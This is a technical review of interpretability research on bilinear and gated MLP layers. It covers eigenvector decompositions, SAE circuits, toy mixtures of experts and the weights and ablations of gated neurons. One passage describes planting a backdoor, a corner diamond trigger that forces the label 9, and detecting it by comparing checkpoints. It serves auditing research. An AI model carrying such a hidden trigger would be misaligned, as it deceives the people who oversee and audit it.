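The layer computes several linear functions of its input, squares each one, and adds the squares with fixed weights. The linear functions don't interact with one another. This rewriting of the layer is exact for every input and requires no data.

### A product decomposed by hand

Take the smallest case, a layer that computes x₁x₂. The symmetric Q has 0 in both diagonal places and ½ in the other two. Its eigenvalues solve λ² − ¼ = 0, so they are +½ and −½. For λ = ½ the eigenvector equation reduces to v₁ = v₂, which gives (1, 1)/√2, and for λ = −½ it reduces to v₁ = −v₂, which gives (1, −1)/√2. Therefore

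x₁x₂ = ½ · ((x₁ + x₂)/√2)² − ½ · ((x₁ − x₂)/√2)² = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)².

With x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 2, that is 25/4 − 1/4 = 6.

In the example of the friendly remark, x₁ is the wording and x₂ is the tone. Their sum is ±2 when they agree and 0 when they don't, while their difference is 0 when they agree and ±2 when they don't. So one eigenvector detects agreement and raises the output, and the other detects disagreement and lowers it. The eigenvectors describe the computation perfectly, but neither is the direction for kind words or the direction for sincerity, so someone looking for the features themselves among the eigenvectors won't find them.

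Squaring also discards the sign of a reading, so an input that matches v and one that matches −v have the same effect. In an image model, an eigenvector has positive and negative regions, and the squared reading is large if the input fills one kind but not the other.

The interaction matrix of a single bilinear neuron with weight vectors w and v has at most two nonzero eigenvalues, ½(w · v + ‖w‖‖v‖) and ½(w · v − ‖w‖‖v‖). But a layer combines many neurons, and for a 512-dimensional input the sum of their matrices could have 512 sizeable eigenvalues. Eigendecomposition only helps if training leaves a few large ones.

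### Digits and clothes

Pearce and colleagues trained a classifier with a single bilinear layer on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and decomposed the matrix for each digit into eigenvectors. Only a small fraction of the eigenvalues were large enough to matter, and removing all but a handful of eigenvectors per digit lowered accuracy by about 0.01%. For the digit 5, the top two eigenvectors with positive eigenvalues detect the horizontal top stroke at two different heights, and the next two detect the bottom curve. Those with negative eigenvalues are less intuitive, but tend to respond to strokes that would make the image some other digit. On Fashion-MNIST, which has pictures of clothes, the top eigenvectors detect edges such as the gap between trouser legs. Retraining from a different random start gave similar top eigenvectors, with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 0.9.

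Pictures that look meaningful are weak evidence, since people easily see strokes in noise. A better test used a puzzle that the AI safety researcher Stephen Casper had set for interpretability researchers. A network labels an image "true" if it closely resembles either a hidden image of a 1 or that image's negative, and the task is to find the rule. Earlier solvers had needed the training data, a hint and considerable ingenuity. In a bilinear network trained on the same labels, the decomposition gave one large positive eigenvalue, and its eigenvector was essentially the hidden image. However, the method doesn't work on Casper's original network, only on the bilinear one, which was built so that the method could analyze it.

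They also used the eigenvectors to attack the classifier. Because the eigenvectors overlap, adding one to an image would also activate those of other digits. To avoid this, they used the top ten positive eigenvectors to calculate a mask whose dot product is 1 with the chosen eigenvector and 0 with the rest. Adding this mask to test images lowered accuracy much more than adding the same pixel values in shuffled order, and pushed the predictions towards the chosen digit. For a model trained without added noise, the eigenvectors showed overfitting to the outer edge of the image, and a mask confined to edge pixels that are active in under 1% of images was enough to cause misclassifications. They built these masks without running the network on any images. The attacks are stronger evidence than the pictures because they show that the eigenvectors can be used to predict the network's behaviour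 on inputs unlike the training data.

### A negation circuit

Language models have no obvious output directions in their middle layers, so Pearce and colleagues trained SAEs on the inputs and outputs of the MLPs and used the SAE features instead. If z_a and z_b are the strengths of input features, then the strength of output feature c is approximately

z_c = ReLU(Σ_a Σ_b B̃_cab z_a z_b),

where B̃ is the array B rewritten in terms of SAE features. The SAEs find the parts, and the layer's weights give the interactions between them.

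The main example comes from a six-layer model with 33 million parameters, trained on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories. One output feature in layer 4 depends on two groups of input features. One group marks negations such as "not" and "never", and the other raises the scores of words like "bad" and "sad". A feature from either group has almost no effect alone, but when features from both groups are present, the output feature becomes active and raises the scores of words like "good" and "safe".

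The matrix for this feature has two outlying eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66, similar to the eigenvalues +½ and −½ for x₁x₂. A sentiment feature by itself activates both eigenvectors about equally, so their contributions cancel. When a negation is also present, the positive eigenvector contributes more than the negative one. An approximation using only these two eigenvectors has a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's actual activation, or 0.76 on tokens where the feature is active.

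A list of active features leaves out this kind of context-dependent behaviour, but the weights show it plainly. The example is a single circuit, which the researchers say they cherry-picked.

They also took output features from this model and from two larger ones, with 162 and 335 million parameters, and measured how well a few eigenvectors could predict each feature's strength. The correlation averaged about 0.65 with one eigenvector, and with two it was above 0.75 for most features. A correlation of 0.75 means that the approximation accounts for about 56% of the variance. These figures cover only tokens on which the feature is active. The correlations are generally lower on other tokens, so the approximation explains how strongly a feature fires better than it explains when the feature fires.

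The result also depends a lot on the SAE. In the largest model, training an SAE for 16 times as long raised the average two-eigenvector correlation from 0.17 to 0.59. The usual measures of SAE quality hardly changed; normalised reconstruction error, for example, fell only from 0.17 to 0.15. An SAE can therefore look almost fully trained by these measures while its features are still poor units for describing the next computation. A researcher who had only the SAE with less training might have concluded that the layer's interactions were too complicated to interpret.

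### Comparisons with ordinary MLPs

The eigenvectors show that one can analyse a bilinear layer, but not that a ReLU network trained on the same task would have learned something messier. *Structural Disentanglement in Bilinear MLPs via Architectural Inductive Bias* (Nema, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) directly compares bilinear and ReLU networks, using small networks on tasks whose correct solution is known.

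They begin with a calculation. Suppose that training moves a bilinear network's interaction matrix Q towards a target matrix made of several perpendicular components (its singular modes) with strengths sᵢ. If Q is already a mixture of the same components, with strengths cᵢ, then gradient descent with very small steps gives

dcᵢ/dt = −(aᵢ² + bᵢ²)(cᵢ − sᵢ),

where aᵢ and bᵢ measure how far the network's two weight matrices already point along component i. No other component's strength appears in the equation. If one now sets the target strength of one component to zero and continues training, that component fades and the others stay where they are. The derivation assumes a squared loss on Q itself and small initial weights, which are supposed to bring Q into line with the target's components in the first place.

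In their most informative experiment, the input has three parts, and the network learns the sum of two products that share the middle part:

y = x₁ᵀA x₂ + x₂ᵀB x₃.

The researchers then tried to remove the first product and keep the second. In the bilinear network, each neuron had specialised in one of the two products or had become inactive, while most neurons in the ReLU network responded to all three parts of the input. Deleting neurons in order of their importance to the first product could remove nearly all of that product from the bilinear network while preserving over 90% of the second, but in the ReLU network both products deteriorated together. Further training on the second product alone erased the first from the bilinear network within 500 steps, but much of it persisted in the ReLU network.

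A ReLU network can approximate these products, as the previous section showed, but it has to spread each one over many neurons. Here the network is hard to interpret because its architecture lacks multiplication. However, the task favours the bilinear network, since each target product has exactly the form that one bilinear neuron computes.

Their other experiments are harder to interpret, partly because in most of them the bilinear network received the two inputs separately, while the networks it was compared with received them joined together. The separation determines which quantities the bilinear network multiplies. But SwiGLU and GeGLU networks did nearly as well as the bilinear ones on several tasks despite receiving joined inputs, so the separation can't fully explain the bilinear networks' results. For example, all the multiplicative networks kept a simulated 3D rotation stable over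 200 repeated predictions, while the networks without products drifted.

In another task, a bilinear network and a ReLU network each learned to step from each of 400 points on a circle to the next. The researchers turned each network's predictions into a table of transition probabilities and applied the table repeatedly. The bilinear network's table stayed accurate for about 80 steps, while the ReLU network's failed before 10. But the bilinear network worked by multiplying values computed from the current point by values computed from a label for which function to apply. There was only one function, so the second factor was constant and the network was a linear function of the point's learned vector. Its success is therefore little evidence about multiplication.

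The evidence from addition modulo 97 is also ambiguous. Nema and colleagues measured how many frequencies each network's scores contained, using an entropy that equals log 97, or about 4.57, for a table of correct answers. The bilinear network's entropy was about 3.5, equivalent to 33 equally strong frequencies out of 97, and the ReLU network's was under 2, equivalent to fewer than 8. They conclude that the ReLU network had memorised a few isolated frequencies. But one frequency is enough to add correctly. If the score for answer c is cos(2πf(a + b − c)/97) for any whole number f from 1 to 96, the correct c always has the highest score. The ReLU network may have learned a solution that uses fewer frequencies.

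### Toy mixtures of experts

Does routing also tidy up what a network stores? Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, looked for superposition in very small MoE models. Their inputs are lists of n independent features, most of which are zero on any given example. Each expert compresses the list to m numbers and then tries to reconstruct it:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

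Column i of W is the expert's direction for feature i. A router sends each input to the top k experts and averages their reconstructions. With one expert, this is the toy model in which researchers first studied superposition.

Their main measure is the number of features per dimension. For a single expert this is ‖W‖²/m, where ‖W‖² is the sum of the squared entries of W and m is the number of dimensions. The sum approximates the number of features because a fully represented feature has a column of length about 1. A ratio above 1 indicates superposition. For an MoE, they average the ratio over the experts, weighted by use. They call a feature "monosemantic" if its direction doesn't overlap with those of other features, a weaker condition than the usual requirement that a single neuron represent it.

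One experiment with 100 features compared a dense model with 20 dimensions to MoEs with 20 dimensions in total, split among 4, 10 or 20 experts. The dense model had the most features per dimension, and this ratio fell to around 1 as the number of experts increased. The formula for features per dimension is ambiguous, because the paper describes each expert's weight both as its probability of being used and as its average share of the output. The two agree only when k, the number of experts used for each input, is 1. Using the average share would understate superposition in the models with 10 and 20 experts, which used k = 2 and k = 5. The four-expert model used k = 1, so the ambiguity does not affect it, and it still showed less superposition than the dense model.

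The MoEs' storage was tidier, but they reconstructed their inputs less accurately than the dense model at every level of sparsity. Their loss was roughly 0.03 to 0.08 higher, though the gap narrowed with more experts. The comparison puts the MoEs at some disadvantage because they used only four or five of their 20 dimensions on any one input.

Chaudhari and colleagues also studied when a model ignores a feature, gives it a dimension of its own or stores it in superposition. In earlier work on dense toy models, small changes in a feature's importance or rarity could cause abrupt switches between these outcomes. Chaudhari and colleagues reproduced these sharp phase changes with one expert, in models with two or three features. With two or three experts, the transitions were mostly gradual, and at intermediate sparsity some models mixed the outcomes unpredictably. The researchers conclude that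 thinking of an MoE as a collection of dense models is misleading, because each expert learns only from the inputs that the router sends it.

Reducing superposition doesn't necessarily make a network easier to explain. The paper describes an idealised MoE with no superposition, in which every possible combination of active features has its own expert. For 100 features with up to five active at a time, that takes about 75 million experts. Each expert would be trivial to understand, and all the difficulty would be in understanding the routing.

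A milder version of this appears in their trained models. In a set of models with ten experts and standard initialisation, 387 of 1,000 experts represented exactly one feature cleanly. The router chose such an expert 67% of the time when its feature was the only active one, but only 18% of the time when other features were also active, so a different expert processed the feature on most inputs that contained it. Results for released models are mixed. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) reports that single neurons inside experts often track one concept, while *RouterInterp* (2026) finds that the features that predict a typical expert's selection fall into about 11 separate clusters.

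### From one layer to many

Nearly all the evidence so far concerns a single layer. Stacking L bilinear layers gives a polynomial of degree up to 2ᴸ, which is 8 for three layers and about 4.3 billion for 32. The degree grows faster with attention. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026) describes a bilinear version of attention in which one layer has degree 5. Adding a bilinear MLP after it raises the degree to 10, so a transformer with L such blocks could reach degree 10ᴸ.

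But the degree is only an upper limit, and a trained network may stay well below it. Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025), in *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*, trained a three-layer bilinear network to recognise digits in photographs of house numbers (the SVHN dataset). They decomposed the whole network without writing out the polynomial, and could delete about 70% of its internal dimensions with no loss of accuracy. In the first two layers, about 90% of the weight (by norm) lay on interactions between an input and a constant, which are linear terms. Most of the real multiplication took place in the last layer. The task does need some multiplication, since a purely linear model got only 23% right, against 85% for this network.

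They found this only by analysing the layers together. When they applied a standard decomposition to each layer separately, the connections between layers seemed to have 83 to 229 effective dimensions, compared with 2 to 13 in the joint decomposition. Some of each layer's apparent complexity therefore involved directions that the rest of the network hardly used.

The algorithm's running time grows linearly with depth but with the fourth power of width. The network was 256 units wide, and at a width of 4,096 each layer would take about 65,000 times as long. Memory grows with the cube of the width, so a single array at that size would have 69 billion entries. Dooms and colleagues also expect deeper models to have more complex interactions across layers, which would be harder to interpret even if one could compute them.

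Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues avoid part of the problem by measuring only how similar two bilinear networks are as functions. They use the cosine similarity between the networks' complete polynomials. They can calculate this layer by layer, because the number of stored weights grows only linearly with depth, even though the number of polynomial terms grows much faster. The similarity equals the average agreement between the two networks' outputs on random Gaussian inputs, but calculating it requires only the weights.

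They tested it on a planted backdoor. While training a one-layer bilinear network on SVHN, they began stamping a small black diamond in the corner of 10% of the images and labelling those images 9. The network learned to answer 9 for 96% of images with the diamond, and its accuracy on clean test images was an unremarkable 81%. The researchers compared checkpoints from before and after the change, and scored each method by how much more similar checkpoints were within each period than across the two:

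| What they compared | Gap between the periods |
|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
| Weights, entry by entry | 0.15 |
| Complete polynomials | 0.24 |
| Polynomials for the digit 9 only | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the diamond | 0.62 |

Comparing the polynomials revealed a change that barely affected outputs on clean images, and it identified the right digit without anyone having to know the trigger. A tool for finding hidden context-dependent behaviour should do this. But the method needs an earlier, clean checkpoint for comparison, which an auditor may not have. It shows that something about the digit 9 changed, but not which input patterns matter. The trigger, a fixed mark in one corner, was also about as simple as a trigger can be. The same paper applies the measure to a two-layer, attention-only language model, where it separates stages of training more clearly than other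 measures do, but that model had no planted backdoor.

### Whether large models could be bilinear

If bilinear layers are easier to analyse, one could build large models out of them, and doing so seems to reduce performance only slightly. In a comparison by Pearce and colleagues on TinyStories, a six-layer model reached a loss of 1.337 with bilinear MLPs and 1.321 with SwiGLU after the same number of passes through the data. SwiGLU needed 6% less training data to match the bilinear model's final loss. Bilinear layers run slightly faster, and with equal training time the losses were 1.337 for the bilinear model and 1.336 for SwiGLU.

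The gap may be no larger in bigger models. The LessWrong post *Tensor transformer variants are surprisingly performant* reports that bilinear and SwiGLU MLPs performed about equally in language models with roughly 500 million parameters. Also replacing the softmax in attention with a bilinear form increased the data needed to reach the same loss by about 4%, though the post estimates that the true effect of the new attention could be anywhere from 15% worse to 10% better. In smaller models, the bilinear variants did much worse.

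Bilinear image classifiers match the accuracy of other networks on some datasets but not others. In *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function*, Abohwo and Mosen (2025) found that two-layer bilinear and SwiGLU networks both reached 97.8% on MNIST, but on Fashion-MNIST the bilinear network reached 84.6% and the SwiGLU network 86.8%. On SVHN, the bilinear networks of Dooms and colleagues were 1.5 to 2.2 percentage points less accurate than ReLU networks of the same depth.

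For now, though, the models that people use have nonlinear gates and softmax attention, and the decomposition isn't exact for them. One can see how far off it is by splitting the SiLU function in two:

SiLU(g) = g/2 + (g/2) · tanh(g/2).

The first term makes the neuron bilinear. The second is the same for g and −g, and it isn't a polynomial, so a layer that contains it has no finite degree. It is small near zero but soon becomes nearly as large as the first term. At g = 4 the terms are 2 and 1.93, which add up to 3.93, and at g = −4 they are −2 and 1.93, which nearly cancel. An eigendecomposition that ignores the nonlinearity would describe the neuron fairly well, up to a factor of ½, when the gate value is small, but it would wrongly predict a strong activation of the opposite sign when the gate is firmly closed.

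Some nonlinear gates interfere less with weight-based analysis. Abohwo and Mosen designed one that levels off for large inputs but still changes sign when its input does. They trained a small MNIST classifier with it, decomposed the weights as if the gate were linear, and got top eigenvectors with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 to those of a bilinear network. This doesn't show that the same approximation works for SwiGLU, because its gate, SiLU, stays close to zero for negative inputs.

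The largest language model in which researchers decomposed a layer in these studies has 335 million parameters, while the largest open-weight models have thousands of times as many. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026), a survey of the wider field, counts only three substantive works on interpretability.

Converting an existing model may be quicker than training a new one. Pearce and colleagues took TinyLlama, a released model with 1.1 billion parameters and SwiGLU layers, and gradually made its gate function linear over 120 million tokens of further training. After another 280 million tokens, its loss was about 0.05 higher than that of a copy with the original gate function, or about 5% higher in perplexity, and the gap was still shrinking. They report only the converted model's loss, not a decomposition of its layers.

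## What the weights of gated neurons show

Even when a model keeps its nonlinear gates, one can learn a good deal about a SwiGLU neuron from its weights without running the model. The neuron has gate weights w₁ and up weights w₂, which produce g and u, and output weights o. It adds a · o to the residual stream, where a = SiLU(g) · u. Since o is fixed, the input affects only the size and sign of a.

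### Four sign combinations

The gate value *g* and the up value *u* can each be positive or negative. The table shows the activation *a* for each combination of signs, first when both values have size 1 and then when both have size 4.

| Gate value | Up value | Activation, size 1 | Activation, size 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive | positive | +0.73 | +15.7 |
| positive | negative | −0.73 | −15.7 |
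| negative | positive | −0.27 | −0.29 |
| negative | negative | +0.27 | +0.29 |

When the gate is open (g above 0), the activation has the same sign as u and can grow without limit. When the gate is closed, the activation has the opposite sign to u and at most about 28% of its magnitude, because SiLU never falls below about −0.28, which it reaches near g = −1.28. Two slightly negative readings therefore produce a weak positive activation, and the neuron adds a little of the same vector o that it adds when both readings are positive. A ReLU gate would give zero in the last two rows.

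Whether an activation counts as positive is partly a convention, because reversing the signs of both w₂ and o leaves the neuron's output unchanged: the two reversals cancel. Reversing the sign of w₁ changes the output, since SiLU scales positive and negative gate values differently.

### Two input directions

When the gate is well open, the neuron roughly computes g · u, which splits into two squares like any other product:

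a ≈ g · u = ¼[(u + g)² − (u − g)²].

The quantities being squared, u + g = (w₂ + w₁) · x and u − g = (w₂ − w₁) · x, are linear functions of the stream. If g and u are both 4, the squares are 64 and 0, so a ≈ 16. If g is 4 and u is −4, they are 0 and 64, so a ≈ −16. Strong positive activations therefore follow the sum of the up and gate weights, and strong negative ones follow their difference.

This argument assumes that g and u are about equal in size. One reason to expect this when the activation is strong is that the model rescales the residual stream to a standard length before the MLP. Suppose w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (0, 1) and x has length 6. If x lies entirely along w₁, then u = 0 and the activation is zero. The activation is largest when x is split evenly between the two directions, reaching 17.7 at x = (4.24, 4.24). At x = (4.24, −4.24), it is −17.7.

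Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) derive this in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* from the gradient of *a*, which is about u · w₁ + g · w₂ when the gate is well open. That is a multiple of w₂ + w₁ when u = g and of w₂ − w₁ when u = −g. They checked 300 neurons from three layers of Gemma 3 4B, and at strong activations the average direction roughly matched the prediction. Most strong activations had an open gate, with positive and negative ones about equally common. They therefore count each neuron as two features, one that adds o and one that subtracts it.

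The approximation gets worse as the gate closes. It overstates the activation by 2% at g = 4, 14% at g = 2 and 37% at g = 1. At g = u = −4 it gives 16, but the real activation is 0.29. The gradient also turns away from w₁ + w₂ when g and u are unequal. At g = 5 and u = 1 it is about w₁ + 5w₂, which is 34° from w₁ + w₂ if the weight vectors are perpendicular and equally long.

A single linear readout along w₂ + w₁ also cannot replace the neuron. The readout is 8 both when g = u = 4 and when g = 8 and u = 0, but the neuron's activation is 15.7 in the first case and 0 in the second. A transcoder feature with that input direction would be equally active in both. It would predict the neuron's strongest activations well, but it would also be active on inputs that open the gate while u is near 0, when the neuron is almost inactive.

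### Enrichment and depletion

If a neuron's output weights point along a direction that it also reads, the neuron strengthens or weakens something already in the residual stream. Sebastian Gerstner and Hinrich Schütze measured how common this is in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*. They computed the cosine similarity between each pair of every neuron's three weight vectors in 12 models from the Gemma, Llama, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen and Yi families, with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. They counted two vectors as aligned if the cosine was above 0.5 or below −0.5. This cutoff is loose, since it allows vectors up to 60° from exact alignment, but chance would almost never produce such a cosine. In OLMo-7B, where the vectors have 4,096 entries, the cosine of two random directions is typically about 0.016 in size.

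They sort neurons into six classes. The shares in the table are for OLMo-7B, calculated from their counts for its 352,256 neurons.

| Class | Up and output weights | Gate and output weights | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | same direction | aligned | 0.07% |
| Conditional enrichment | same direction | not aligned | 34.7% |
| Depletion | opposite directions | aligned | 0.24% |
| Conditional depletion | opposite directions | not aligned | 3.5% |
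| Proportional change | not aligned | aligned | 6.8% |
| Orthogonal output | not aligned | not aligned | 54.6% |

An enrichment neuron adds more of the direction it reads, and a depletion neuron removes some of it. In the conditional classes, the gate reads a different direction, which determines whether this happens. Suppose the up and output weights lie along a direction for "the next word is *review*", and the gate weights along one for "the next word is a verb". When a verb is likely, a conditional enrichment neuron strengthens the existing evidence for or against *review*, and a conditional depletion neuron weakens it. In a proportional change neuron, the gate and output weights share a direction, and the up value determines how much of it the neuron adds or subtracts.

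Conditional enrichment is a fairly mild kind of multiplicative interaction. If o is a positive multiple of w₂, the neuron multiplies the stream's component along w₂ by 1 + k · SiLU(g), where k is a positive constant that depends on the lengths of the two vectors. With k = 0.1, the factor is 1.39 at g = 4 and 0.97 at g = −1. The gate changes the feature's strength but not its direction, so a probe trained on the stream before the layer should still work after it. A steering vector along w₂ would grow in contexts where g is positive and shrink slightly where g is negative.

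The mix of classes changes with depth in a similar way in all 12 models. Conditional enrichment is the most common kind of alignment in the early-middle layers. In Llama-3.2-3B, a quarter of all neurons write along a direction that they read, rising to half in layers 7 to 11, and over 80% of those are conditional enrichment neurons. The median cosine between up and output weights is positive in the early layers and negative in the last few. Aligned neurons are less common in late layers and more often belong to the depletion and proportional change classes. Some models, including OLMo, also have many conditional depletion neurons in the later-middle layers.

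Gerstner and Schütze suggest that the early-middle layers add related facts to a concept (Dublin to Ireland, for example) and that the last layers remove what isn't needed for the next prediction. The cosines are consistent with this idea but don't test it. They are seldom close to 1, so most enrichment neurons add something related to what they read. The weights alone can't show that the addition is a useful fact.

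### From weights to words

Researchers usually interpret a weight vector by taking its dot product with the learned vector of every token in the vocabulary, as the model does with the final stream vector, and looking at the highest-scoring tokens. One proportional change neuron in OLMo-7B has output weights that lower the score of *when*. Its gate opens if *when* is not yet a likely next word. With the gate open, the neuron's effect depends on whether the context makes words about time likely. If it does, the up value is negative, which reverses the effect of the output weights and raises the score of *when*. If it does not, the up value is positive and the neuron lowers the score further.

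Many products do not make one concept's effect depend on another. The gate and up weights of most neurons are nearly perpendicular, but they can still detect the same concept, because two perpendicular vectors can both be similar to a third. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), for example, each have a cosine of 0.71 with (1, 1). Gerstner and Schütze found neurons whose gate and up weights both seem to detect the same concept, such as the word *well*, and call this double checking. It makes the detector more precise, because a neuron with one reading would respond to half of all possible directions, while one that requires two perpendicular readings to be positive responds strongly to only a quarter of them. In such a neuron, the concept lies near the sum of the gate and up weights.

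A single list of top tokens often mixes several concepts. In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) therefore split each weight vector into parts. Their method rotates the vector until its scores concentrate on a few tokens, while a penalty keeps it close to the original. It then sets those tokens aside and repeats the search, 50 times per vector. They describe a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, each time combining the parts of the gate weights, which determine whether the neuron fires, with the parts of the up weights that correspond to that sign.

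They compared these descriptions with ones based on the texts that activate a neuron most, for 150 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Another language model judged the comparisons. Their descriptions won 63% to 69% of comparisons against the strongest rival method on moderately strong activations. They nearly tied with a simpler method that uses both activating texts and top tokens on the strongest activations. The comparison doesn't isolate what the weights contribute, because the model that described each part also saw texts that activated that part.

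### Which combinations occur on real text

In *GLUScope*, Gerstner and Schütze (2026) present a tool that keeps the four sign combinations separate. They ran OLMo-7B on about 20 million tokens of its training data. For each neuron, they recorded how often each combination occurred and which texts produced its largest values.

One depletion neuron in the last layer has output weights that raise the score of *again*, while its gate and up weights both point towards "not *again*". Its gate value was positive and its up value negative in 67.7% of cases, which made the activation negative. The cosine between the gate and up weights is 0.72, so if stream vectors were spread evenly around zero, the two values would have the same sign about 75% of the time. In the strongest examples of the positive gate and negative up combination, the next word was usually an adverb such as *meanwhile*, *instead*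 or *later*. The negative activation lowers the score of *again* in these cases, perhaps because it would otherwise compete with those words.

When both values were negative, which happened 17.3% of the time, the neuron had the opposite effect. The largest activations came where *again* was the correct or a plausible next word, for example after *once*, and the neuron raised the score of *again*. According to its weights, the neuron removes what it reads, but in these cases it reinforces what it reads. The approximation by two squares also fails in these cases, because it works only when the gate is open.

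The activations in this group reached only 1.58, compared with extremes of 3.48 and −5.12 when the gate was open, so a tool that displayed only a neuron's strongest positive and negative activations would have missed this neuron's most easily interpreted function. These small activations can still reflect strong evidence for *again*. Since SiLU is never below −0.28, an activation of 1.58 with a closed gate requires a strongly negative up value, about −5.7 or lower.

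The weights probably predicted the signs poorly because stream vectors are not spread evenly around zero. Tuomi (2026), in *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction*, found that the stream has a component that stays nearly constant across ordinary text and keeps most gates closed. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a SwiGLU model whose gates have no threshold parameter, removing this component at one layer increased the share of open gates by 30 percentage points. Removing the same amount along a random direction had almost no effect. Predicting how often a gate opens therefore requires the average stream vector as well as the gate weights, and finding that average requires running the model on text. The average also depends on the kind of text. In Phi-2, an older model without gated neurons, the average for code had a cosine of only 0.76 to 0.84 with the average for prose.

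In *Closed Gates Leak*, Dam and Gopalakrishnan (2026) found that between 62% and 83% of gates were closed on a given token in the ten gated models they studied. When its gate is closed, a neuron with enrichment weights writes weakly against the direction it reads. Oh, Ahn and Yu (2026), in *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs*, likewise note that the sign implied by a gated neuron's weights can differ from the sign of its effect on real inputs if its gate is usually closed. This mismatch may be most common among enrichment neurons. Using the GLUScope data, Gerstner and Schütze found a strong negative correlation between the up-output cosine and how often a neuron's gate is open, so the neurons whose weights look most like enrichment tend to have their gates open least often.

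The frequency and size of an activation don't show how much it matters to the model's output. GLUScope doesn't measure, for example, how often the depletion neuron's small push towards *again* changes the predicted word. But small activations can add up. Dam and Gopalakrishnan measured how strongly each MLP opposes the previous layer's update in response to it. Closed neurons whose output weights point along their up weights accounted for 71% to 140% of this opposition, depending on the model. The share can exceed 100% because other neurons reinforce the update. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, the opposition averaged about 34% of the size of the earlier update. When they set the closed-gate activations of one MLP to zero and left its input unchanged, the opposition fell to about −1%.

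## Ablation and description of gated neurons in released models

A neuron's weights show what it can do, but researchers have to run the model on real text to learn how often the neuron's gate opens and whether its output matters to the model's predictions. In late 2026, several groups did this with released models. They switched neurons off, or wrote short descriptions of them and tested whether the descriptions were right. The groups disagree about how easy gated neurons are to understand.

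### One job for each sign

The dispute began with Nick Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which the interpretability company Goodfire published in October 2026. Each neuron has two poles, one for positive activations and one for negative. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a dense model with gated neurons, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs. Cammarata does not yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%.

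Counting each neuron's two poles separately already allows for multiplication. When the gate is open, the sign of the up value determines whether the neuron adds or subtracts its output vector, so one neuron can do two unrelated things in different contexts and still count as two poles with one main function each. If the 10% of exceptions fell on poles at random, about 81% of neurons would have one main function at each pole, but those two functions could still differ. Shabalin and Piotrowski counted each neuron as two features for the same reason.

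The 90% also depends on how many of the weaker activations are included. A neuron for the *Titanic* responds more weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines, and a neuron for Donald Trump responds weakly to MAGA hats. Including such activations gives neurons additional, related jobs, though Cammarata finds that it seldom makes a neuron look incoherent. Errors in the tools can also make a neuron look less coherent than it is. Some of the *Titanic* neuron's apparently unrelated activations came just before the word "boat", which the tool missed because it only looked at the preceding text. In small samples that Cammarata examined more closely, about 97% of strong activations were "non-arbitrary mixtures". This is a looser standard, and the figure is about the sum of the 90% and the 7%.

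Cammarata explains most of the remaining untidiness as the result of neurons extending from one input to related ones. One neuron first detected "iy", then extended to "diy", and then to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The inputs look unrelated unless one knows this history. On this view, the neuron responds to them because they are related, whereas superposition would explain them as unrelated things stored together to save space.

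Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, gives theoretical reasons to expect something similar. The residual stream needs compression much more than the MLPs do, and superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. A method that decomposes a model's weights also found fewer active MLP components than there are neurons. Linsefors still expects superposition in the residual stream, where researchers usually apply SAEs and probes.

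Older studies found neurons much less interpretable. In 2023, researchers at Anthropic gave the median neuron of a small one-layer model a score of 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Neither model had gated neurons. Gates might explain the improvement, since a neuron that can multiply can represent "A and B" by itself. But the newer models are also larger and better trained, the tools have improved, and nobody has separated the effects of these changes.

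### Removing the weak activations

The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports more controlled experiments on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. In each layer, the experts that the router selects for a token have 4,096 neurons in total. When Tigges and colleagues kept the 320 with the strongest activations and set the other 92.2% to zero, the model's loss rose by 2.9%.

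Loss is the average of −log P(correct next token). If it starts at 2, a rise of 2.9% takes it to 2.058, and the typical probability of the correct token falls from 13.5% to 12.8%. This is a small increase for removing so many activations. But because loss is an average, it would rise by the same amount if the model predicted 99 tokens out of 100 exactly as before and made the correct token 330 times less likely on the hundredth. A behaviour that occurs once in a million tokens could disappear without changing the 2.9% figure.

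Part of this sparsity comes from the gates. Dam and Gopalakrishnan found that most gates are closed on any given token, and a closed gate allows only weak activations. *ExpertWeaver* (2026) also finds that gating makes activations sparse from token to token, with some neurons active across tasks and others specialised. Even without a gate function, multiplying two readings concentrates the total squared size in fewer values. For independent Gaussian readings, the largest 7.8% of products contain about 62% of the total squared size, compared with about 38% for the largest 7.8% of single readings. We should therefore expect multiplication to produce a few strong activations among thousands, whether or not the neurons mean anything. The ablation also shows that predictions mostly depend on those few.

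Selecting activations by strength removes nearly all of one of the four sign combinations, the double negatives, even when the up value carries a lot of evidence. This is because the activation is weak when the gate and up values are both negative. Tigges and colleagues restore reasoning by using double-negative activations, which suggests that reasoning depends on some of them and that the small rise in loss understates the damage. Weak activations can matter in this way, as in Gerstner and Schütze's *again* neuron, whose clearest function appeared in activations that never exceeded 1.58.

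### The number of neurons per token

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested whether the sparsity holds beyond this one model. It reversed the experiment by fixing the permitted rise in loss at 2.9% and measuring how many neurons each model had to keep. The 23 models ranged from 270 million to 35 billion parameters; 17 were dense and six were mixtures of experts.

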